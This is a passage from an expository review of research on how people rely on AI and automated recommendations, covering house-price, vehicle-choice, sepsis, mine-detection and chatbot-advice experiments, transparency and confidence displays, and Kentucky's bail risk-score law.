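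In the main experiment, 302 people without special expertise judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of them. One group saw its prediction and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence with the prediction hidden, and a third saw the evidence on all three prices with no prediction. Le and colleagues report over-reliance and under-reliance, from which the following rates of agreement follow:

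| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 59% | 54% | 5 points |
| Evidence on all three prices | 76% | 53% | 22 points |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices were best at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They also scored better on average on a measure that rewards being confident when right and unsure when wrong, and they took no longer. But they rejected more correct answers than people who saw the prediction, which would matter more with a more accurate model. The full evidence reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and with right ones by about 7. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then found the right price, these effects would cancel out when the model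 was wrong about 24% of the time. In practice some people would pick the other wrong price, so the model would have to be wrong more often than that for the evidence to lead to more correct choices.

Evidence can also mislead people when it comes without a recommendation. In a smaller follow-up, Le and colleagues asked people to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price.

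A second test, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), found no gain from offering evidence on request. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. He scored the estimates by their average squared distance from the truth (0 for no and 1 for yes), so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. People who could open evidence for and against scored 0.230, those with no help scored 0.200, and those who saw only the model's estimate scored 0.173. The differences between the five groups were not significant (*p* = 0.154), so the experiment doesn't show that evidence on request did harm. With only four estimates per person, it could also have missed a modest benefit.

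Several differences between the two experiments could explain the results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, whereas Kornowicz made people ask for it, and only 63% opened it in every round. His model was also right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool, and at that 25% error rate the rough calculation for house prices would predict little or no gain. People who saw only his model's output were given a probability, which already indicated how reliable the prediction was meant to be, whereas Le and colleagues gave the predicted category without a probability.

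Kornowicz asked participants how they had made their estimates. Those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, compared with 1.6 among those who could request evidence. Withholding the answer evidently didn't make people study the facts more closely. They may have relied on the program to pick out the facts that mattered.

Answers such as "medium price" and "a 70% chance" don't specify an action, though researchers on this topic often call any answer from a machine a recommendation. Both experiments compared a conclusion with the evidence behind it, so their results bear on how much of the inference people should do themselves. They do not directly show what happens when a system also specifies an action.

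A prediction may also serve Miller's purpose if it is shown late enough. Sporsem and colleagues followed a Norwegian hospital's trial of a program that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team showed clinicians the estimate only after they had decided on further treatment. Clinicians trusted it once they could examine it in detail and compare it with their own assessment, and a simple graph helped them more than technical explanations of the model. The trial involved nine infants and three clinicians, so it is better evidence of what clinicians want than of whether their decisions improve.

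### Following a chatbot's personal advice

Millions of people now get chatbot advice that nobody has told them to follow. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how often people act on it. 2,302 people in Britain each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

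Of the people who had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they followed the advice. This makes the first figure less striking, since many people will say they followed advice if asked, and a suggestion to try a new recipe is easy to follow. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of what discussing a problem added. That difference still relies on self-reports, and some people may have done what they were already planning to do. However, people who found the advice more surprising were more likely to follow it, which suggests that existing plans don't fully explain the result.

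Luettgau and colleagues also prompted the chatbot to give actionable advice in half of the conversations about personal problems and general advice in the other half. The choice of prompt made no reliable difference, though actionable advice should have had more effect if being told what to do makes people more likely to act. This is a weak test of wording, because the two prompts produced almost the same density of concrete suggestions, and GPT-4o gave advice even in the conversations about hobbies.

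Luettgau and colleagues also found almost no overall relationship between the stakes of advice and whether people reported following it. They used language models to rate how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each piece of advice was. People reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes. The researchers took these results as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance to the consequences of being wrong.

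That reading may be too strong, because following important advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad. The researchers had filtered out replies that a specially trained model judged harmful, and after the study they found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have rejected dangerous advice, because they received little, if any. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people were less likely to adopt a chatbot's moral advice when it justified the advice badly, so people do not seem to follow whatever a chatbot says.

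The advice had no clear lasting benefit. People who had discussed personal problems felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but there was no difference by the follow-up. Those who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better.

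People may become more willing to follow a chatbot's advice as they use it more. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Participants' self-reported uptake of its advice, measured after each session, rose slightly but steadily from day to day. They also rated the chatbot as increasingly competent, although they had little chance to find out whether its advice worked. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so practice with the surveys or the order of the topics could explain some of the rise.

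The two studies differ on whether personal details make advice more persuasive. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, giving the chatbot information about the user raised the reported rate of following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Akbulut and colleagues found that uptake began lower with personalised chatbots. They suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them already. But one of the personalised chatbots relied on memories of earlier sessions and had none on the first day, when uptake was already lower. The instruction to personalise replies may therefore have put people off more than the chatbot's use of information about them.

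Participants in both studies could ignore the chatbot in private and without penalty. If the reports are roughly accurate, people will often act on a machine's advice even when nobody orders them to, the machine has no official standing, and following it doesn't protect them from blame. But the participants had discussed their own problem with the chatbot, which may have made them more receptive than a judge would be to a recommendation from a program she didn't consult.

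### Why instructions misled people about the police but not about sepsis

The crisis-line and sepsis experiments conflict less than they seem to, because only the crisis-line experiment included a report. It is still unclear why poor recommendations misled people in one experiment but did no measurable harm in the other.

The number of choices is a plausible explanation. Participants who doubted a recommendation to call the police could only obey it or do the opposite, while physicians who doubted a sepsis recommendation could change part of it. The pilots in the icing simulator also had to choose between two nearly opposite responses, and wrong commands did more harm than wrong information. But a wide choice of treatments can't be enough by itself, because all the sepsis physicians had the same choices, and those given options to avoid did worse than those given a single recommendation.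 Having one plan to react to may also matter. Researchers could test the effect of the number of choices by adding a middle option to the crisis line, such as sending a medical team with police on standby, or by limiting physicians to accepting or rejecting each treatment.

With biased recommendations, clinicians in the crisis-line experiment showed almost the same racial disparity as non-experts (1.54 and 1.55). Their medical expertise may not have extended to judging from a short summary whether a stranger would become violent. In the sepsis experiment, 78% of the physicians considered themselves experts in treating the condition, which may have helped them see which part of a recommendation to change. Because the researchers assigned the forms of advice at random, expertise is unlikely to explain why one form worked better than another.

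The kind of error may matter too. A recommendation to stop fluids and vasopressors can look wrong to a specialist who sees the patient's blood pressure falling. The biased model's errors were harder to detect, because sending the police to any one caller might have seemed reasonable. The bias was visible only across many calls, and each participant saw just eight.

Time pressure probably explains little of the difference between these two experiments. Both were online surveys in which people could reread the case, and the sepsis physicians took a median of 106 seconds per decision. Time pressure may matter more when comparing either experiment with the icing simulator, because a pilot whose aircraft is about to stall may have time only to follow or reject a command, not to work out which part is wrong and change it.

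## Experiments on transparency

Suppose a hospital program tells a doctor "give fluids now" because a patient's blood pressure is falling. The instruction may be wrong because a reading is out of date, the diagnosis is mistaken, or the patient has a heart condition missing from the program's data. The doctor sees the same three words in every case, and transparency should help her tell the cases apart. Researchers have tested many versions of it, from charts of a system's reasoning to a one-line warning that the system can make mistakes. In most of their experiments, the extra information changed how much people trusted or agreed with a system, but it less often helped them reject wrong output.

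### What one instruction would have to disclose

Each of the five assumptions behind a directive calls for a different disclosure. For this imaginary instruction, they might read:

| Assumption | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Inputs | "Blood pressure is 84/50, from two minutes ago. The latest blood test is six hours old." |
| Inference | "The likely cause is sepsis. The program was right about 78 of the last 100 similar patients." |
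| Context | "The program has not ruled out heart failure and cannot read notes from other hospitals." |
| Costs | "The program recommends fluids when the chance of benefit is above 20%, because it counts a missed case as four times as bad as needless fluids." |
| Execution | "Give 500 ml over 15 minutes, then measure blood pressure again. Stop if breathing gets worse." |

Some of these lines are easier for the doctor to use than others. She can easily see that the blood test is old. The track record is harder to use, because it doesn't show whether this patient is one of the 78 or one of the 22. The line about heart failure shows her what to check before giving fluids, since extra fluid can overload a failing heart. If she thinks needless fluids are as bad as a missed case, her own threshold is 50%, and the line about how the program weighs these errors shows her that it will recommend fluids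 too often for her.

Blood pressure changes by the minute, but the program weighs harms the same way for every patient, so the hospital could teach doctors the weighting once instead of showing it on the screen. Experiments have mostly tested disclosures about inputs and inference. Far fewer seem to have tested whether people decide better when they know how a system weighs harms.

### Status, reasoning and projected outcome

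The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues used these three parts to model what a machine should show its operator. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, a US Army study, describe the model's three levels:

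- Level 1 is what the system is doing now, with its goals and plans.
- Level 2 is why it chose that plan, given the opportunities and constraints around it.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen next, and how uncertain that is.

For the patient who may need fluids, level 1 would include the aim of raising her blood pressure, level 2 the suspected sepsis, and level 3 the program's prediction of her blood pressure in 15 minutes. These levels cover inputs, inference and execution fairly well. The model doesn't require designers to disclose how a system weighs harms, although they could treat that as part of its reasoning.

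Boyce and colleagues tested three levels of transparency on 45 college students, who watched a simulated robot vehicle travel with a squad of soldiers. Fifteen students saw only coloured icons for the state of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. Another 15 also saw zones that would help or endanger the vehicle, such as rough ground or likely shelling. The last 15 saw all of this plus the vehicle's expected state at the end of its route and how certain each zone was.

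When the researchers asked why one of the vehicle's resources had run down, students who saw only the icons, which didn't contain the answer, scored 31%. Students who also saw the zones scored 86%, and those who saw the projections as well scored 79%. On the questions that the researchers compared across all three displays, the groups' average scores were between 76% and 78%.

Trust rose during the session only among students who saw the zones without the projections, and no two groups differed significantly when compared directly. The vehicle gave no advice, so the experiment can't show whether understanding it would have helped anyone reject a bad instruction.

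In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. The students had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, and to allow for conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle, and the students could accept or reject its advice, which was right 75% of the time.

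For half the missions, the display showed only the weight the program gave each factor. For the other half, it added bar charts of the scores the program had calculated for both vehicles, with symbols for the conditions it had taken into account. This detailed display covered all three levels of Chen's model.

Half of the students also saw how confident the program was. Among those who did not, the detailed display raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91%, but rejection of wrong advice only from 72% to 73%. These rates imply that students chose the right vehicle in about 82% of missions with the basic display and about 87% with the detailed one, almost entirely because they followed right advice more often. Students also trusted the program more with the detailed display and made each correct decision about a second faster.

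With the basic display, the program may not have improved the students' accuracy. In 20 practice missions without the program, they had chosen correctly 84% of the time, although they took about two seconds longer. Since practice came first, they might have done even better alone by the end of the session.

Tatasciore and colleagues report that several earlier experiments with similar tasks had the same pattern, in which transparency led people to accept right advice more often but to reject wrong advice little or no more often. In one, by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, a more transparent display made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. In another, by Gegoff and colleagues in 2023, transparency did help people reject wrong advice, but only in blocks of trials where the researchers had told them that reliability was low. Perhaps people study a system's reasoning closely only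 when they expect to find mistakes in it.

### Why explanations often fail

The bar charts in the vehicle experiment contained evidence of the program's errors. If the program overlooked rain, for instance, the rain symbol was missing from its chart. But to notice this, a student had to find the rain on the map and see whether it lay on a vehicle's path, which was a large part of the original task. Checking the charts therefore took almost as much work as doing the task without them, while accepting them took much less.

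In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment all affected over-reliance.

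Mazes are well suited to explanations. Finding the way out may take a minute, but seeing whether a proposed path runs through a wall takes only a few seconds, so even someone who expects few errors has reason to check. If checking took 50 seconds, anyone unwilling to spend a minute solving the maze would probably accept the answer unchecked.

Medical explanations are usually harder to check. If a system recommends giving fluids immediately because a blood test suggests sepsis, a doctor can quickly see whether the test belongs to her patient. But to check whether sepsis explains the result, she has to make much of the diagnosis herself. An explanation is therefore more likely to help doctors notice incorrect data than a mistake in how the system interpreted it.

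In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found that explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased program. The 457 clinicians judged the causes of patients' breathing failure and were right 73% of the time without help. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw answers from a program that the researchers had deliberately biased, and by 9.1 points when the program also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answers. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

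Explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive, because a person who has read reasons for an answer may stop looking for reasons against it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested people working with an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, and led to no better results than showing only the AI's confidence.

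More recent findings are mostly similar. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely on a system more but did not help them tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which making a model easier to interpret had only a modest effect on people's performance.

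Reviews of operators' displays are more favourable to transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues cite three, including a 2023 meta-analysis, that link greater transparency to more accurate use of automation without slower decisions or a higher workload. The findings may differ partly because researchers measure success differently. If a system is usually right, people's overall accuracy can rise simply because they accept more of its advice, as it did in the vehicle experiment.

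### Confidence

A statement of confidence takes far less effort to read than an explanation, and it bears directly on whether the system's inference is sound in a given case. In the vehicle experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw a statement with each recommendation that the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in it. They had learned beforehand that these words meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the program was right at exactly those rates.

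On missions where the program was less confident, the students who saw its confidence caught more errors but also refused more good advice. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% of its right advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was only somewhat confident, they accepted 87% and rejected 74%. Overall, they did no better than students who never saw its confidence.

The students may also have had little to gain from confidence information. Their rates of acceptance and rejection imply that they were right 88% of the time on missions with highly confident recommendations, where accepting everything would have made them right 90% of the time. On the other missions they were right about 82% of the time, far better than the 60% they would have scored by accepting everything. If they had followed every highly confident recommendation and changed nothing else, their overall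 score would have risen by only about one percentage point. Confidence information could have helped more only if it had also made them better at checking the doubtful recommendations.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots in icing conditions were less prone to automation bias when a display kept them informed of their aid's confidence. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Some pilots always disagreed with low-confidence advice. This worked well on average because the advice was usually wrong, but it also made them reject the advice that was right.

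Whether someone should reject low-confidence advice depends on how good her own judgement is. If a program gives a 60% probability that a patient needs fluids, a doctor who would be right 80% of the time alone should go with her own view when they disagree, but a medical student who would be right half the time should still follow the program. The same disclosure can therefore justify opposite actions, even when both people understand it.

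### False alarms and misses

A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a system tends to make. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied this with 70 adults who searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right about 83% of the images in both of its settings, but one setting produced more false alarms and the other more misses. Half of the 100 images in each setting contained a mine:

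| Setting | Mines found | False alarms | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 39 of 50 | 6 | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 45 of 50 | 12 | 79% | 88% |

Someone who knows the setting should rely more on an alarm when false alarms are rare and more on silence when misses are rare. Knocton and colleagues told only half of the participants about the setting before each block.

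The informed participants trusted the aid more. They were about equally willing to report a mine in both settings, while the uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. But knowing the setting didn't make people better at distinguishing mines from other objects. Participants were right about 81% of the time with the aid in either setting, and 84% of the time in a later block without it.

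The wording may have weakened the disclosure. The script told participants to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of the trials, but these were the false alarm rates for mine-free images only. Half of the images were free of mines, so anyone who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. The figures in the last two columns might have been more useful to disclose, since a person who sees a rectangle needs to know how often rectangles are right.

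### Known strengths and weaknesses

A system may be more accurate for some cases than for others. Behzad and colleagues tried to show participants how the accuracy of one program varied. The program predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. They trained a second, simpler program on the first program's mistakes to sort people into groups by how often the first program was right about them. Participants could then read, for example, that the first program was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for people similar to the one being assessed.

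In the experiment, 272 participants each made 40 predictions. Some had no AI, some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence or its accuracy for similar people. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers picked the cases so that the extra figure was suitably low for four of these errors and misleadingly high for the other four.

This table shows how each disclosure multiplied the odds of accepting an answer, compared with seeing the answer alone:

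| Disclosure | Answer right | Answer wrong, low figure | Answer wrong, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

All six effects were statistically significant. If someone would otherwise accept 75% of wrong answers, showing a low accuracy figure for similar people would reduce that to about 62%, and showing a misleadingly high one would increase it to about 85%. Across all eight errors, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so neither disclosure significantly changed how often people accepted wrong answers. In real use, the result would depend on how often the figure is low when the system is wrong, which is a property of the system that no display can improve.

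Participants were right 78.0% of the time alone, 79.0% with only the AI's answer, 82.5% with the answer and the AI's confidence, and 81.5% with the answer and the AI's accuracy for similar people. The last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. Behzad and colleagues didn't report whether they also did significantly better than people who saw only the answer, but a rough calculation from their figures gives *p* ≈ 0.04 for confidence and 0.15 for accuracy for similar people. The gains are modest, since anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 80%.

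*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 418 people in Britain judged 15 outputs from a program that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. Before they began, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's output, even though the patient's skin was the same. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

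Learning about this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect on how closely people's trust in each prediction matched the program's accuracy. A person's experimental group explained about 3% of the variation in that match, while the set of 15 cases they saw explained about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with particular cases matters more than what people learn in advance.

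The statistics don't fully support that conclusion. Suppose everyone trusted the program at 70% whatever they saw, and it was correct on 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another. People who saw the first set would appear perfectly calibrated and people who saw the second would be off by 20 points, although nobody had learned anything. When the researchers analysed trust itself, instead of the gap between trust and accuracy, the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation.

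Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, but the researchers didn't reveal the true diagnoses, so participants had little chance to learn which predictions were wrong and adjust their trust. Participants only rated the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether knowing the program's weakness would have helped them reject wrong ones.

### General warnings

Chatbots commonly display a brief warning such as "AI can make mistakes". The warning doesn't help anyone check a particular answer, because it appears under both right and wrong ones. At most, it could change how much people trust the system as a whole, or what they use it for.

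Zhou and colleagues compared this kind of warning with more detailed ones about using chatbots for health information. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only the brief warning. The rest read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad reply. Some cards were specific to health, and some participants also read how language models produce such errors.

The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and health-specific cards reduced it more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no clear additional effect. But participants who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot than those who saw only the brief warning (3.85 versus 3.97 out of 5).

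People who had read the cards did become more selective about what they would use a chatbot for. They were less comfortable using one instead of ordinary web search for medical questions or help with a disability, but their preference for chatbots as emotional company didn't change. Choosing suitable tasks is a reasonable way for people to protect themselves when they lack the knowledge to check individual answers.

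The fall in trust may partly reflect what people thought the researchers wanted. Participants had just rated the importance of each risk and written about what they had read, so they could probably guess that the cards were meant to make them more careful. Because nobody had to accept or reject advice, the experiment can't show whether detailed warnings help people spot bad advice. It also can't show whether the brief warning has any effect, since every group saw some form of warning.

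### Declining to advise

A system could also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Suppose a program would get 80 of 100 cases right, but it withholds its answers to 20 of them, half of which would have been wrong. Of the 80 answers it still gives, 70 (87.5%) are right. Someone who accepts all 80 has to get more than 10 of the remaining 20 cases right on her own to do better than if the program had answered everything.

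An AI that sometimes declines to give advice could also change how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. An AI advised one group on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's choice on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

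The effect depended on how expert people considered themselves. Among the 115 who rated their financial skill highest, acceptance was 38.2% if the AI always advised and 53.3% if it sometimes declined. Among the others, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that was not significant in the main analyses. The effect differed significantly between the two groups. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement and welcome a break from it.

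The result may have another explanation. On the two decisions where the AI would have declined to give advice, the group that always received advice got a recommendation for one of two equally good options, even if they had already chosen the other. People who considered themselves experts may have tired of a program that objected to good decisions for no clear reason. If so, the experiment is stronger evidence that pointless advice does harm than that withholding advice helps.

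The experiment also can't show whether declining to advise helps people reject wrong advice, because all of the advice was right. Participants had learned that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful, but its silence carried no information because the researchers chose the silent decisions at random. A system that declined only when it lacked a crucial fact would be more informative, especially if it named the fact. For example, a doctor who saw "No advice: heart failure not ruled out" could investigate that possibility.

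### When there are only seconds to act

Even with the detailed display, students in the vehicle experiment took nearly 11 seconds to make each correct decision. A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" has to respond within seconds and has no time to read a chart of the system's reasoning, so before the flight she has to learn most of what she would otherwise need to check.

A pilot using TCAS needs to know its limits, such as its less accurate bearing data and its inability to detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and has to practise the climb. That leaves the cockpit display to show, at a glance, whatever can change from one flight to the next, such as whether the system is working.

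A very short signal can still help a busy person. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people did better with alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high" than with single-level alarms. Those participants were also doing another task, so a quick indication of likelihood may have been more useful to them than to students who could concentrate on one decision.

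The evidence for teaching people in advance is mixed. In Skitka's simulator, explaining the two kinds of automation error reduced how many wrong directives students followed, but it didn't help them notice problems that the aid had missed. Telling people about the mine detector's false alarms made their responses steadier, but no more accurate. A few minutes of instruction may be too little. Pilots practise in simulators, and railway signallers work with the same system for years.

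Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied experienced signallers in Britain, who supervise a system that sets routes for trains. The system uses the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict that from experience. If they expect a poor choice, they can set a route themselves before the system does, or switch the system off for one section of track.

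The researchers watched signallers at four centres for 90 minutes each and asked them to rate the system with a questionnaire. The strongest dimension of trust was understanding what the system was doing and why, whereas laboratory studies had usually found that trust depends most on a system's reliability and competence. Some trust ratings also differed between signallers who intervened more often and those who intervened less often.

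Reliability may still be essential to signallers' trust. A railway can't use a signalling system that often fails, so these signallers had all worked with a dependable one, and differences in reliability could explain little of the variation in their trust. The study also can't show whether understanding leads to trust, or whether signallers who trust the system take more interest in how it works. It does show that operators can learn to anticipate a system that displays almost nothing about its planned actions. But the system acts by itself, so the signallers were deciding when to step in rather than whether to follow an instruction.

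### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Much of this research assumes that transparency should calibrate people's trust, but work published in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that goal. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between correcting how much people trust a system and helping them decide when to rely on it. Their cards lowered trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on the system. They also cite research suggesting that people who lose trust in a system may avoid it altogether instead of using it more selectively.

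As the example of Ann showed, a person's trust can match a system's overall accuracy even when that person accepts all of its wrong answers. Trust is also hard to measure. Ventura and colleagues asked people to rate how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. One view is that designers should therefore set trust aside and ask whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

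A defender of calibration could reply that this objection applies only to trust as an overall average. Lee and See wanted people to trust the right component at the right moment. A doctor who trusted this way would doubt the instruction "give fluids now" when the blood test was six hours old and follow it when the test was fresh, which would help her reject the wrong instructions. Trust also affects how closely people check a system, and a pilot with only seconds to act has to depend on the trust she has already formed. Behaviour is also a poor guide to trust when people have to comply.

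The reply preserves calibration as an ideal but makes calibration harder to demonstrate. To show that a display calibrates trust in this finer sense, an experimenter has to show that trust falls in the particular cases where the system is wrong. If the right answers are known and people are free to refuse, it is simpler to record which advice they reject. Trust ratings are more useful when people have to comply, or when nobody yet knows whether the advice was right.

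## Court records of judges given recommendations

Bail judges make decisions that send people to jail, whereas volunteers in an experiment know that their answers will not. Court records of judges' decisions can show whether a recommendation changed them, but seldom why. Kentucky's records are especially useful because the state introduced risk levels before it introduced recommendations.

### Kentucky's risk score and the 2011 law

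After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant may go home to await trial. The judge can demand a payment, called money bail, or release the defendant without one. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a 2018 Kentucky case in which a man who could not pay $7,500 spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

In 2011, pretrial officers, who worked for the court, interviewed each defendant and filled in a 12-question checklist. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a past felony conviction added 1. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk of missing court or being rearrested, 6 to 13 meant moderate risk, and 14 to 24 meant high risk. The officer then phoned a judge, described the case, and gave the risk level but not the number of points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

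In June 2011, a new state law added a directive to the reported risk level by recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for defendants at high risk, and it didn't change how officers calculated the score.

The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants were rated low or moderate risk, but judges had released only about a third without money bail. Albright calculates that legislators would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4 to match what judges were already doing. They set the cut-off at 14 because they wanted fewer people in jail, so the recommendation was based on a policy goal as well as predicted risk.

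### Two defendants on either side of the cut-off

If police arrest Dan while he has another case pending (7 points), and he has missed court before (2), has misdemeanour convictions (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2), he scores 13. If Eve has the same record but can't show that she has a means of support, she gets one more point and scores 14.

Before the law, the judge could hear that Dan was at moderate risk and Eve at high risk. After it, the judge heard the same two levels, but the state also recommended releasing Dan without money bail. If judges then released people like Dan more often than people like Eve, the reason could be either the recommendation or the word "moderate". To separate the two, Albright needed to know how judges had treated such defendants when only their risk levels differed.

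Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. The law also required police to stop making arrests for some minor offences, so she left those offences out. The records cover two years after the law but less than three months before it, so the "before" figures are less precise.

### Changes over time

Albright's first method compares low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Before the law, judges released 31% of the low-risk and moderate-risk group without money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points more than the share for high-risk defendants. If judges had become more lenient for an unrelated reason, such as crowded jails, they would probably have released more high-risk defendants too.

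A 15-point rise from 31% is an increase of about 50%. The rate of release without money bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. But judges still demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

### The jump at the cut-off

The second method covers only defendants close to the cut-off, like Dan and Eve. Albright estimated how much more often judges released people just below 14 points than people just above, then compared that difference before and after the law.

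Some jump existed at the cut-off before the law. People just below the cut-off had a better risk level, and fewer of them had felony convictions (about 40%, compared with 60% just above). Both differences remained after the law, so subtracting the earlier jump from the later one should leave the effect of the recommendation.

| Cut-off | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
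| Moderate to high | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the share of defendants released without money bail differs by 6.2 percentage points. Albright describes this as an increase of about 40%, because judges released 16% of defendants with a score of 14 without money bail.

### Judges who had ignored the scores

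Both estimates have the same weakness. Officers and judges could leave the risk level out of their phone call until June 2011, when the law began requiring them to consider it. Some judges may have released more people like Dan after that because they were hearing the word "moderate" for the first time.

Albright uses the cut-off between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges used the risk levels before the law. The law recommended release on both sides of that cut-off, so any jump there must come from the risk level or from differences between the defendants. The jump before the law was 80% as large as the jump after it (7.9 / 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases.

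The other 20% of cases could account for part of the 6.2 points. If the risk level caused the whole 6.5-point jump before the law, and judges used it in only 80% of cases, its full effect would be 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points. Extending that effect to the remaining 20% of cases would add 1.6 points. The recommendation would then account for 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30–40%.

Only part of the fall from 50% to 30–40% comes from correcting for judges who had ignored the scores, because the 50% figure covers everyone at low or moderate risk and the 30–40% figure covers only people near the cut-off.

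The 30–40% range is also less certain than it looks, because it leaves out sampling error and depends heavily on the 80% estimate. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the risk level could explain the entire 6.2 points under the same calculation.

In her other check, which doesn't depend on that estimate, Albright looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had a score of 0, meaning no previous convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Judges could see that these defendants were low-risk without hearing the official level. The share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. These defendants made up only 7% of cases and were far from the cut-off, so the check can't confirm the 30–40% figure. But it is good evidence that the recommendation influenced judges beyond giving them information about who was dangerous.

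An earlier draft by Albright also compared effects by defendants' race, but the April 2025 version dropped that analysis.

Judges can demand money bail less often without fewer people being jailed. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. But a brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Both findings can be true because some of the people released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

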